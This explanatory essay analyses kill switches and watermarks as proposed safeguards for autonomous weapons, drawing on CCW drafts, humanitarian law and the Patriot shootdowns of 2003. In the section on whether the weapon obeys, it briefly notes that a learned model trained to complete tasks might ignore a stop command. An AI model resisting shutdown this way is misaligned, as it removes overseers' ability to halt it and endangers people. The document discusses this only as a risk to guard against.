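# Kill switches and watermarks as required safety features for autonomous weapons

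## Autonomous weapons and the two proposed safeguards

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Some governments, lawyers and researchers want autonomous weapons to have built-in safeguards, and proposals include kill switches and watermarks. A kill switch is any built-in means of stopping the weapon after activation. A watermark is an identifying mark that ties the weapon to whoever made, owned or used it. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists that could require either one. In November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the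 CCW states gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument without settling whether it will be binding.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most states now work from wording by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that drafted elements of a possible instrument between 2024 and 2026. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft of 18 December that year, covers any working combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to do any of the three. A weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects or injures people. The wording does not mention artificial intelligence, and a weapon that matches radar signals against a stored list can qualify without it.

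In September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final version, the chair explained on the record how delegations should read it. According to the United Nations transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, the chair said that a system should be judged by what it can do. The group had considered proposals to look instead at the purpose of the design or the weapon's primary function, and had not adopted them. Read plainly, this covers a quadcopter with an autonomous attack mode even when a pilot is flying it by hand. There is a good reason for this test, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of academics, had pointed out years earlier. If a weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets and waits only for a human "go", converting it to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch" (ICRAC, 2018).

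A remotely piloted drone without such a mode falls outside the definition because a person watches the video, picks the target and decides to strike. Many other weapons, such as fire-and-forget missiles, fall between remotely piloted and autonomous weapons because they steer themselves to a target a person has already chosen. A bill in the U.S. Congress would classify these as semi-autonomous, provided that they engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator selected earlier. The GGE chair drew much the same boundary. A weapon is autonomous in the GGE's sense if the people planning an attack name only a category, such as "tanks in this valley", and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, but not if they determine the targets themselves, for example one particular enemy formation.

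Several delegations thought this left a gap. Ireland argued, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the more out of date the operator's original judgment about the target becomes. A formation that the operator picked out an hour ago may have moved on, surrendered, or driven into a village. The objection is strong, and it also bears on kill switches, because somebody might want to call the weapon back as that judgment goes out of date.

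At the other end of the scale are automatic weapons such as mines ("automatic" here has nothing to do with machine guns). A mine stays where someone put it and goes off when something meets a fixed trigger, such as pressure. It does not search for targets or compare what it detects with a target description. Still, it differs from an autonomous weapon only in degree. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in an area as fully autonomous, and such a gun closely resembles a mine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has drawn on this resemblance. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of persons, which is nearly word for word how the 1997 Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine.

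### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to the use of any weapon. Four of its ideas recur in the debate over kill switches and watermarks.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. A related rule protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can tell such a soldier from one who is still fighting. Haines says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that these weapons do not understand contextual signals the way a human does.

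Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. It is a judgment about one attack at one moment. In *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic describes this judgment as more than a quantitative calculation and doubts that a machine could ever replicate it.

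Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, must choose weapons and timing with the aim of sparing civilians, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is the most direct basis for the kill switch in existing law, because an attacker who cannot call off a weapon cannot fulfill the duty once the weapon is on its way.

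Lawyers disagree about when these duties must be performed. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides verification into four parts. The attacker must gather information, judge its reliability, decide whether that type of object is a lawful target, and confirm that the particular object about to be hit is one. In Sari's example, deciding in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher. When a person has chosen the target, all four parts can be complete before launch. When the weapon chooses the target, the last part can only happen after launch. The proportionality assessment must also wait, because nobody can weigh the harm to a target's surroundings before the target has been found.

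According to Sari, the ICRC holds instead that humans must make all the legal judgments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. On this view, the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, so the ICRC calls for tight limits on targets, area and duration. Sari replies that the ICRC also wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, and that with a weapon of this kind only the machine can do so. Sari's argument about timing is stronger. It leaves three possibilities: the weapon hands control back to a person before it strikes, makes the assessment itself, or breaks off whenever the situation goes beyond what it can lawfully handle. The third would be the least technically demanding, though the weapon would abandon many attacks, and it amounts to a kill switch that the weapon triggers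 on itself.

The fourth idea is command responsibility, a phrase people use loosely. In everyday military usage, it means that commanders answer for the forces and weapons they employ. In criminal law, it means more narrowly that a commander is guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, so the doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons neatly. Prosecutors also generally have to show that an accused person acted with intent or knowledge. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a commander who launches a weapon which then kills unforeseeably, out of anyone's sight, is unlikely to face prosecution. Critics call this the accountability gap. *Warfare* counters that some human still decided to switch the weapon on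 and is a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but concedes that this looks less fair the less predictable the weapon was. The GGE's draft states the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but leaves open how anyone would identify the responsible person after a particular strike.

### Weapons in use, and the test near Bakhmut

Whether autonomous weapons are already in service depends on what one counts. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* described them as not yet in widespread development and noted that US policy does not prohibit them. Yet some fielded systems easily fit the GGE's wording. Israel's Harpy, a munition that Sari uses as an illustration, can fly to an area without a known target, circle while it listens for radar emissions, compare what it detects with a library of hostile air-defence systems, and dive on a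 match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, also select and engage targets on their own, and the people supervising them react far more slowly than the machines. All three systems attack objects (radars, missiles and rockets), but the sharper dispute is over weapons that target people.

The public record is much thinner there. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to take control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If a pilot chose the target first, the drone is steering itself but is not autonomous in the GGE's sense. The same article cites a UN finding that drones caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026.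 Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure does not count them separately, so it does not show what autonomy contributed. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) cautions more generally that public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in a given attack.

The most widely cited case is a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. It became public in June 2026, when the Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described it at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, on the Ukrainian news site Главком, gives the fullest account. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they searched a set section of the front and attacked whatever their recognition software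 identified as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found several dead soldiers and one destroyed truck.

Very little of this is established. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and officially Ukraine fields no weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. No recording of the attack exists. The claim that the ten quadcopters killed those soldiers is inferred from what was seen on later flights, on a stretch of front where soldiers were also dying from many other causes. The date is also unclear. Главком places the test two years before the report, which would be mid-2024, but also during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's best-known one, around Bakhmut, was in 2023. Kokhanovskyy is not a disinterested witness either. According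 to *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* (РБК-Україна), he now runs Aero Center, which had no part in the test but is developing a largely automated battery of interceptor drones. Some commentators omit these caveats; Castellanos-Jankiewicz states as fact that at least two combatants died.

The account is still useful, and Kokhanovskyy goes against his commercial interest in saying that the test was a one-off and that the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack prevented wider use. Nothing in the description is technically surprising, but it is best treated as a manufacturer's plausible claim. An earlier claim, in a 2021 UN report, also remained unconfirmed. The report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths. The accounts of Bakhmut include no forensic analysis like the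 one investigators carried out after a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### Two proposals for two harms

A kill switch addresses the fear that a weapon will go wrong, whether or not it malfunctions, and nobody will be able to stop it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon sent after the bus while it carries troops may arrive when it is carrying passengers again. A unit may also surrender, a ceasefire may begin, or the software may misidentify a target. In each case, a person who learns of the problem could prevent the deaths if the weapon still responds to commands, and a weapon that expires or disarms itself could limit the damage even if nobody notices. The argument is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on how good the machine's judgment is.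 But the safeguard depends on someone or something noticing the problem, and on the stop taking effect before the strike. In the Bakhmut account, the operators had no way to intervene, so only a device aboard the drones could have ended the search early.

The identifying mark addresses a different fear, that nobody will be held accountable for an attack. According to Small Wars Journal, drones flying with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A mark that survived in the wreckage, or that the drone had transmitted in flight, would give investigators a starting point for attribution, meaning identifying which state, unit or person was behind an attack. Accountability also requires that state or person to answer to a body able to impose consequences, and a mark cannot create such a body. A mark might also deter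 violations if commanders expected investigators to trace their weapons, but only to the extent that accountability is likely to follow attribution.

Both ideas are older than the current drone war. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) set out switching rules for autonomous weapons. Among other things, a weapon should disarm if it loses mobility or non-combatants capture it, destroy itself if hostile forces capture it, and accept an override of an order it has not yet carried out. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) recommended that every autonomous robot have a legal custodian, registered with a national or international authority as motor vehicles are. The authority would hold the custodian responsible for any wrong the robot did.

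No government or researcher seems to have proposed kill switches and watermarks together. Kill switches come from debates about human control, and watermarks from debates about evidence and blame. The GGE's December 2025 draft reflects this separation, with a clause on deactivation but none on marking. Pairing them is reasonable, since a kill switch is meant to prevent harm and a watermark to help assign blame afterward, but evidence for one does not support the other.

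For autonomous weapons, a "watermark" is any physical, radio or digital feature that links a weapon to a maker, owner or user, such as a serial number stamped on a motor or an identification signal that a drone broadcasts. This is much broader than the sense most people now know from AI-generated pictures and text, where a watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect later. In a weapon, that kind of hidden signal is one type of watermark, called a "digital watermark", which a developer might place in the weapon's software or in the AI model that recognises its targets.

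## The kinds of kill switch

"Kill switch" is as loose a term as "watermark". It covers at least seven arrangements, which differ in who or what triggers them, what they depend on, and what state they leave the weapon in, so a government that promises a kill switch commits itself to little unless it specifies which kind.

### Seven ways to stop a weapon

The mildest kind lets a person or the weapon's own software abort a single attack. The weapon then continues its mission, still armed and able to attack something else. Harpy, for example, automatically breaks off its attack when the target radar stops transmitting.

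In remote deactivation, a person sends a stop command to a weapon already in operation, ending its mission. This requires a communications link, a working receiver and somebody who knows there is a reason to stop. The term does not specify what the weapon does next. Depending on its design, it might fly home, land where it is or blow itself up.

The CCW's mines protocol, the United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), already defines three automatic forms of kill switch. A self-destruction mechanism "secures the destruction of the munition" and can be built in or attached externally. A self-neutralization mechanism must be built in, and it makes the munition inoperable without necessarily destroying it. Self-deactivation needs no special device, because the munition stops working through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery, that it cannot operate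 without. A United Nations (2010) draft on cluster munitions repeated these definitions almost word for word, so delegates in Geneva will probably read the terms this way even where a text leaves them undefined.

Drones fit the last definition awkwardly. A quadcopter's flight battery soon runs flat, but its owner can recharge it, so the exhaustion is hardly irreversible. The fuze that sets off the warhead may also have its own power supply, so whether a drone with a flat battery has deactivated in the protocol's sense depends on the fuze.

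Preset limits of time and area take effect even if nobody notices a problem. The mission planner sets how long and where the weapon may operate, and the weapon checks its clock and position against those limits. The main US policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) also suggested limiting the types of target and the number of engagements. The designer still has to decide whether a weapon that reaches the edge of its area turns back, lands or destroys itself, all of which are compatible with ending an engagement.

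A lost-link rule sets what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can work like the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. But a designer can just as easily program the weapon to keep attacking, in which case the rule is not a kill switch.

In the 2012 version of its directive, the Department of Defense ruled out one such design by barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets without an authorised operator if communications failed. The 2023 version no longer contains that rule. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. But the department used to forbid this behaviour in semi-autonomous weapons, and its officials can now approve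 it, or waive the review in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

| Form | Who or what triggers it | What it needs | State of the weapon afterwards |
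|---|---|---|---|
| Abort of a single attack | A person or the weapon's software | A link, if a person triggers it; otherwise sensors that can detect the reason to stop | Armed and still on its mission |
| Remote deactivation | A person | A link, a working receiver and a person who knows of the problem | Depends on the design: returned, landed, crashed or destroyed |
| Self-destruct | A set time or event | A clock or sensor, and a charge that works | Fragments, after an explosion |
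| Self-neutralization | A set time or event | A clock or sensor, and a built-in disabling device | Inoperable, but possibly intact with its explosive inside |
| Self-deactivation | A vital component running out | No special device | Inoperable, but intact with its explosive inside |
| Preset limits of time and area | The clock or the weapon's position | A clock, and a position fix for limits of area | Depends on the action attached to the limit; possibly still armed |
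| Lost-link rule | Loss of contact with the operator | A way to tell a brief dropout from a real break | Depends on the rule; possibly still attacking |

### What "and/or" lets a state choose

Under the kill-switch clause in the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Timely deactivation lets people intervene, but it fails if nobody notices the problem or the command does not arrive. Self-destruction works without human action but does not let anyone intervene before the set time.

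Suppose a munition can search for six hours and then destroys itself, and a ceasefire begins in the second hour. The munition satisfies the clause but can go on killing people for four more hours. Another munition stops whenever it receives a stop command, but it crashes in a field beyond radio range. It also satisfies the clause, and its warhead lies there until someone clears it or picks it up. Which safeguard is weaker depends on the harm in question, and the draft lets a state choose the one that does not address that harm.

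Self-deactivation is the least demanding option. A manufacturer could argue that any battery-powered drone already has it and that the clause therefore requires no design change. The 1996 definition, which requires irreversible exhaustion that leaves the munition inoperable, would block that argument in many cases, but the draft does not refer to it. The draft also does not define "timely", which could mean before impact, before the next attack, or before the end of the mission.

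States have written a stricter version before. For mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, other than anti-personnel mines, the 1996 protocol requires, "to the extent feasible", a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature. If the main mechanism fails, the mine is still meant to stop working when its battery dies. Under the GGE's "and/or" wording, one safeguard can replace another instead of backing it up.

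There is a decent argument for the looser wording, because the definition of an autonomous weapon covers everything from small drones to the Phalanx gun on a warship. A Phalanx that self-destructed would endanger its own ship, and a remote stop adds little to an interceptor that flies for a few seconds. It would be better to match the requirement to the weapon, with a stop command wherever the operator has a link and automatic expiry for any munition that leaves its user's reach. Most loitering munitions would then need both.

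The clause is also one of several measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. The draft's firmest wording on these measures requires states to take them into account when they design, develop and use the weapons. Negotiators kept working on the text after December. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a version of 5 June 2026, draft final reports from July and September, and a final report.

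### Approval before firing, and the emergency stop

A kill switch is different from human approval before firing, though people often confuse the two. If the operator does nothing because they are asleep, busy or out of contact, a weapon that needs approval for each target will not strike, but one with only a kill switch still can.

US policy draws this distinction. An operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but the operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Department of Defense gives manufacturers some reason to build in that ability, because operator-supervised weapons skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at materiel. But the department's definition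 of an autonomous weapon also covers weapons that no operator can override. Its closest equivalent to a general requirement is an ethical principle for AI that people must be able to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle allows either option, and a system can disengage from one target and remain active.

American doctrine may be moving from approval towards supervision. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version describes humans initiating actions today and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or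 strike targets autonomously. That can be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future. If that future arrives, people will have to use a kill switch to stop some actions that they can now prevent by withholding approval.

A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, objects to any talk of a "loop" because it suggests a continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. The contributor would rather emphasise the human judgement that authorises force before a weapon is deployed. This is a fair description of fire-and-forget missiles, but prior authorisation cannot replace a kill switch, because authorisation is complete at launch and a kill switch matters only after that. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at the GGE in September 2026 that the draft should not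 be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A kill switch is compatible with that reading, since the operator does not have to steer the weapon, but someone must be able to learn that it should stop.

The red button on a factory machine is also a misleading comparison. An industrial emergency stop cuts the power as fast as possible, even if that damages the equipment, and designers usually build the circuit so that a broken wire also stops the machine. This works because a factory machine is normally safe without power. Cutting the motors of an armed drone over a town would drop its warhead onto whatever is underneath, and the impact may set it off.

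So a stop command has to make a flying weapon do something, such as climb away, fly to an empty area, land or detonate at height, and each of these requires time, working controls or the luck that nobody is below. Rocket ranges destroy errant rockets in flight, but they keep people out of the area where the pieces are likely to fall. A ground robot is more like the factory machine because it can stop where it is, though its ammunition remains a problem. "Deactivated" therefore needs a different definition for each type of weapon, and the draft does not define it for any of them.

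### Musandu's switching rules

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014), by an independent researcher in Nairobi, was an early attempt to write such behaviour down. In Musandu's design, the weapon converts what its sensors detect into a "codified key", a record of the weapon's identity, the time, the target's characteristics, whether the target is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, and how much fuel and ammunition remain. The weapon generates a new key every time it senses a target, even one it has already sensed. Each key triggers one of fourteen switching rules.

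Four of the rules lead towards an attack, one by inviting a human operator to carry it out. Most of the rest are kill switches of some kind. Under the "mistaken-abort" rule, a missile breaks off its attack when its sensors show that what seemed to be a man planting a roadside bomb is a toddler playing marbles. If a target complies with a demand to surrender, the weapon keeps tracking it but does not fire. A cessation-of-hostilities rule works partly as a preset time limit, because the weapon can use its own clock to detect that a ceasefire timetable has begun. If a sensor or software fault has corrupted the key, the weapon does not start the attack.

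Musandu also considered what happens if one key triggers several rules at once. The command module registers a "key clash", waits for another key, and cancels any action that the weapon has not yet carried out. This is a sensible default for attacks, since an ambiguous key then does not cause the weapon to fire.

The rules exist only as a design, because Musandu deliberately left out the source code. They also assume that the weapon can recognise the toddler, which is the hardest step. None of the fourteen rules specifies what the weapon should do if it loses contact with the command centre, although the cessation-of-hostilities rule and the exchange of keys both involve that centre.

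### Cases that strain the definitions

A loitering munition, such as Harpy, circles until it finds a target and then dives. If the operator can call off the attack at any time until the final dive, the munition has an abort function, which returns it to circling with its warhead armed. It has remote deactivation only if the operator can also end the mission. In either case, the operator has no kill switch during the dive. Musandu's override rule has a similar gap because it stops only actions not yet carried out.

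How useful a wave-off is depends on when the munition selects its target. If the munition selects a target and circles for another minute, an operator who can see the choice can veto it, though whether people react well enough in a minute is a separate question. If it selects a target and dives in the same instant, the operator can wave it off only before then. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise both munitions as having a wave-off until the final dive. A useful definition would therefore specify the last moment the wave-off works relative to target selection, because measuring from launch or impact hides this difference.

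Deactivating one drone in a swarm may not stop its attack. Musandu wanted weapons to exchange keys and swap tasks, so that one robot could call in another with a more suitable payload. If an operator deactivates a drone that has just passed its target to a neighbour, the attack continues. A stop command for a swarm therefore has to follow the task or reach every member that might take it over. The GGE's definition covers a functionally integrated combination of "one or more weapons", so a cooperating swarm can count as one system. On that reading, deactivating a single member would not satisfy the clause, and a limit on the number of engagements would apply to the whole swarm. But the draft does not say so expressly, and a state could treat each drone as a separate weapon.

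Lost-link rules also become ambiguous in a swarm, because a drone may lose contact with its operator while it can still hear its neighbours. Ordinarily, the link counts as lost when the operator cannot reach the drone. If the designer counts contact with any other member as a link, however, the whole swarm can drift out of its operator's reach without triggering any lost-link rule. Members can relay a genuine stop command to drones that the operator cannot reach directly, but relays also give an enemy more places to interfere.

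The last case is a weapon that stops firing but stays armed on the ground. A drone obeys a stop command, or reaches the edge of its permitted area, and lands in a field. It has stopped searching for targets, and its operator can report that it is deactivated. But if the fuze still works, the munition is still operable, so it has neither neutralized nor deactivated itself as the 1996 protocol defines those terms. It may be as dangerous as a mine to a farmer who picks it up. The protocol's definition of a mine might not cover it, though, since nobody designed the drone to lie in wait for a person or vehicle.

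Musandu's rules could produce this outcome. One rule disarms a weapon that can no longer move, and another destroys it. A robot with a broken track would trigger both, which is a key clash, so the command module would cancel both actions and wait. The next key would presumably cause the same clash. Doing nothing when in doubt is a safe default for attacks, but here it would leave a stranded weapon armed.

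The 1996 United Nations protocol already addresses a version of this problem. Some mines carry an anti-handling device, which goes off when somebody tampers with the mine and could keep working after the mine's battery runs out. The protocol therefore bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can still function after the mine itself has stopped working. A comparable rule for autonomous weapons would have to cover the fuze as well as the motors and the targeting software.

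## Whether a person can stop an autonomous weapon in time

Remote deactivation is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch". The case for requiring it rests on the idea that a human can catch the weapon's mistakes. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A person notices that an attack is going wrong.
2. That person correctly judges that it should stop.
3. The person sends the command while there is still time for it to work.
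4. The command reaches the weapon.
5. The weapon obeys.

If all five premises hold for a particular attack, the switch prevents the harm. If any one fails, the attack goes ahead as if the weapon had no switch. Jamming can stop the command from arriving, but the other premises can fail even when the communication link works perfectly.

### The timing condition

A stop command works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop < time left before impact

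The time left to stop an autonomous weapon starts when the operator could first see that it has picked the wrong target. The stopping time is how long the weapon takes to carry out the stop order, for example by pulling out of a dive.

A drone that locks on to a target 200 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second will hit it in 10 seconds. Suppose the operator needs four seconds to notice that the target is a civilian van and three to decide to stop, the command takes half a second to arrive, and the drone takes a second and a half to turn away. That takes nine seconds in total, so the drone misses the van with one second, or 20 metres, to spare. If the operator had been looking at another screen for two seconds, the drone would have hit the van. At 30 metres a second, it would hit in under seven seconds, too soon for the same operator to stop it.

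The human part of the process takes seven of the nine seconds, so a faster radio would barely help. A designer can do more by giving the operator more time. Many drones in Ukraine already steer themselves from 500 metres away, and a lock-on at that distance gives 25 seconds at 20 metres per second. The designer could also program a pause between choosing a target and attacking it. Both measures make the attack more likely to fail, since the target may drive off or shoot the drone down in the meantime. But lock-on distance and approach speed largely determine whether anyone can use the stop command in time. If a rule requires the command but sets no minimum time to use it, the manufacturer decides how much time the operator gets.

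An operator can stop an autonomous weapon in time much more easily when the reason to stop appears before the weapon has picked a target. If a ceasefire begins while a munition still has three hours of searching left, its operator has up to three hours to recall it, though it may find something to attack in the first minute. Remote deactivation therefore works much better for recalling a weapon than for vetoing an attack at the last second, which is needed to catch misidentified targets.

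### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how people can fail to notice and judge an error even when they have a stop command. Both involved Patriot, the US Army's system of radars and missiles for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, so Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon with a kill switch.

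The first accident happened on 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

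This crew noticed the track and made a decision, but they lacked information that could contradict the computer. The criteria in its software covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British inquiry thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

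A person who sees only what the weapon's own sensors and software report is poorly placed to catch its mistakes. This applies to a drone operator whose only view is the drone's camera feed, with the target already labeled by the software. A useful stop command therefore needs a second source of information as well as a communications link. This is more expensive, and most proposals for kill switches leave out the second source.

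The inquiry also found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

After that accident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then a radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which the Army later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy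 F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Someone could have aborted the missile after it was launched at the F/A-18, but nobody did. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence at the time to end the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The board's reports are classified, so outsiders cannot check how many seconds the director had or what was on the screen. The board and Hawley could both be right, since the evidence may have existed without enough time for anyone to put it together.

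The Patriot's record in the invasion helps to explain why crews trusted it. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, of which nine hit or probably hit Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared those nine missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights. Two fatal misclassifications in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, but real targets were so rare that even this low rate made 18 percent of the launches wrong. A crew that believed the computer every time it called for a launch would have been right nine times out of 11, often enough to come to trust it, although that record was far too poor to justify the trust.

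Psychologists call unwarranted reliance on a machine "automation bias". Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) applies the term to the 2003 crews (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it). Automation bias affects the use of a kill switch in two ways. People monitor the machine less carefully, and when they have to decide, they tend to do what it recommends. The general who requested the study described the monitoring job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how anyone could be vigilant at the right minute.

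Hawley's diagnosis deserves some weight because he made it early. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he warned the Army against relying on automatic mode, and one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. Still, the 2007 study is a case analysis, based on his team's work in 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. This method cannot separate automation bias from other problems, such as short training built on rote drills, inexperienced soldiers in key posts and missing information. The study also examines two shootdowns and does not count the times a crew correctly overruled the machine. An experiment could better isolate the effect of automation bias by showing comparable crews the same tracks with and without the machine's label and comparing how often they stopped a bad engagement.

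After the second accident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That rule would have prevented both shootdowns. Hawley says it also took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley supports better training, but by 2017 he had come to think that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Army had by then taught crews to question the system's classifications, yet similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

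Patriot is a severe test because its crews had a minute or less to act. Slower weapons give operators more time but require longer supervision, and people are bad at staying alert for the hours a munition may spend searching. Operators who have been watching a machine work are also slower to notice something abnormal and take longer to regain control.

### Whether the weapon obeys

Obedience is probably the safest of the five premises for conventional software, but the F/A-18 case shows that it can also be the problem. The director meant only for the launchers to get ready, and they did exactly what the order told them to do. In the mode the batteries were using, getting ready amounted to firing.

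An operator might believe that a stop command ends the mission when it only cancels the current attack, or might send it in a mode that gives it a different effect. Engineers would need to test the command in every mode, with operators who have not been told which mode the weapon is in. A weapon that runs on a learned model might also continue after a stop command, because training that rewards a system for completing its task can teach it to do so.

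### What the steps add up to

Suppose the operator notices 95 percent of wrong attacks, judges 90 percent of those correctly, and sends the command in time in 80 percent of the cases that remain. Suppose also that 70 percent of commands arrive and that the weapon obeys 99 percent of those. All five figures are invented. Together they give:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.47

The switch would stop fewer than half of the wrong attacks, although no single step fails more than 30 percent of the time. Multiplying the steps' success rates is valid as long as each rate covers only cases that passed the earlier steps.

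With these figures, making the weapon obey every stop command it receives would add less than one percentage point to the overall chance of stopping it. Raising the share of commands that arrive from 70 to 90 percent would lift that chance to about 61 percent. Timing can matter more than either. If the drone is so fast that the operator acts in time in only 20 percent of cases, the chance drops to about 12 percent. In practice, an operator who is tired or busy will notice less, judge worse and act later, so those three rates would fall together. A test on a quiet range with a fresh operator would overstate all three.

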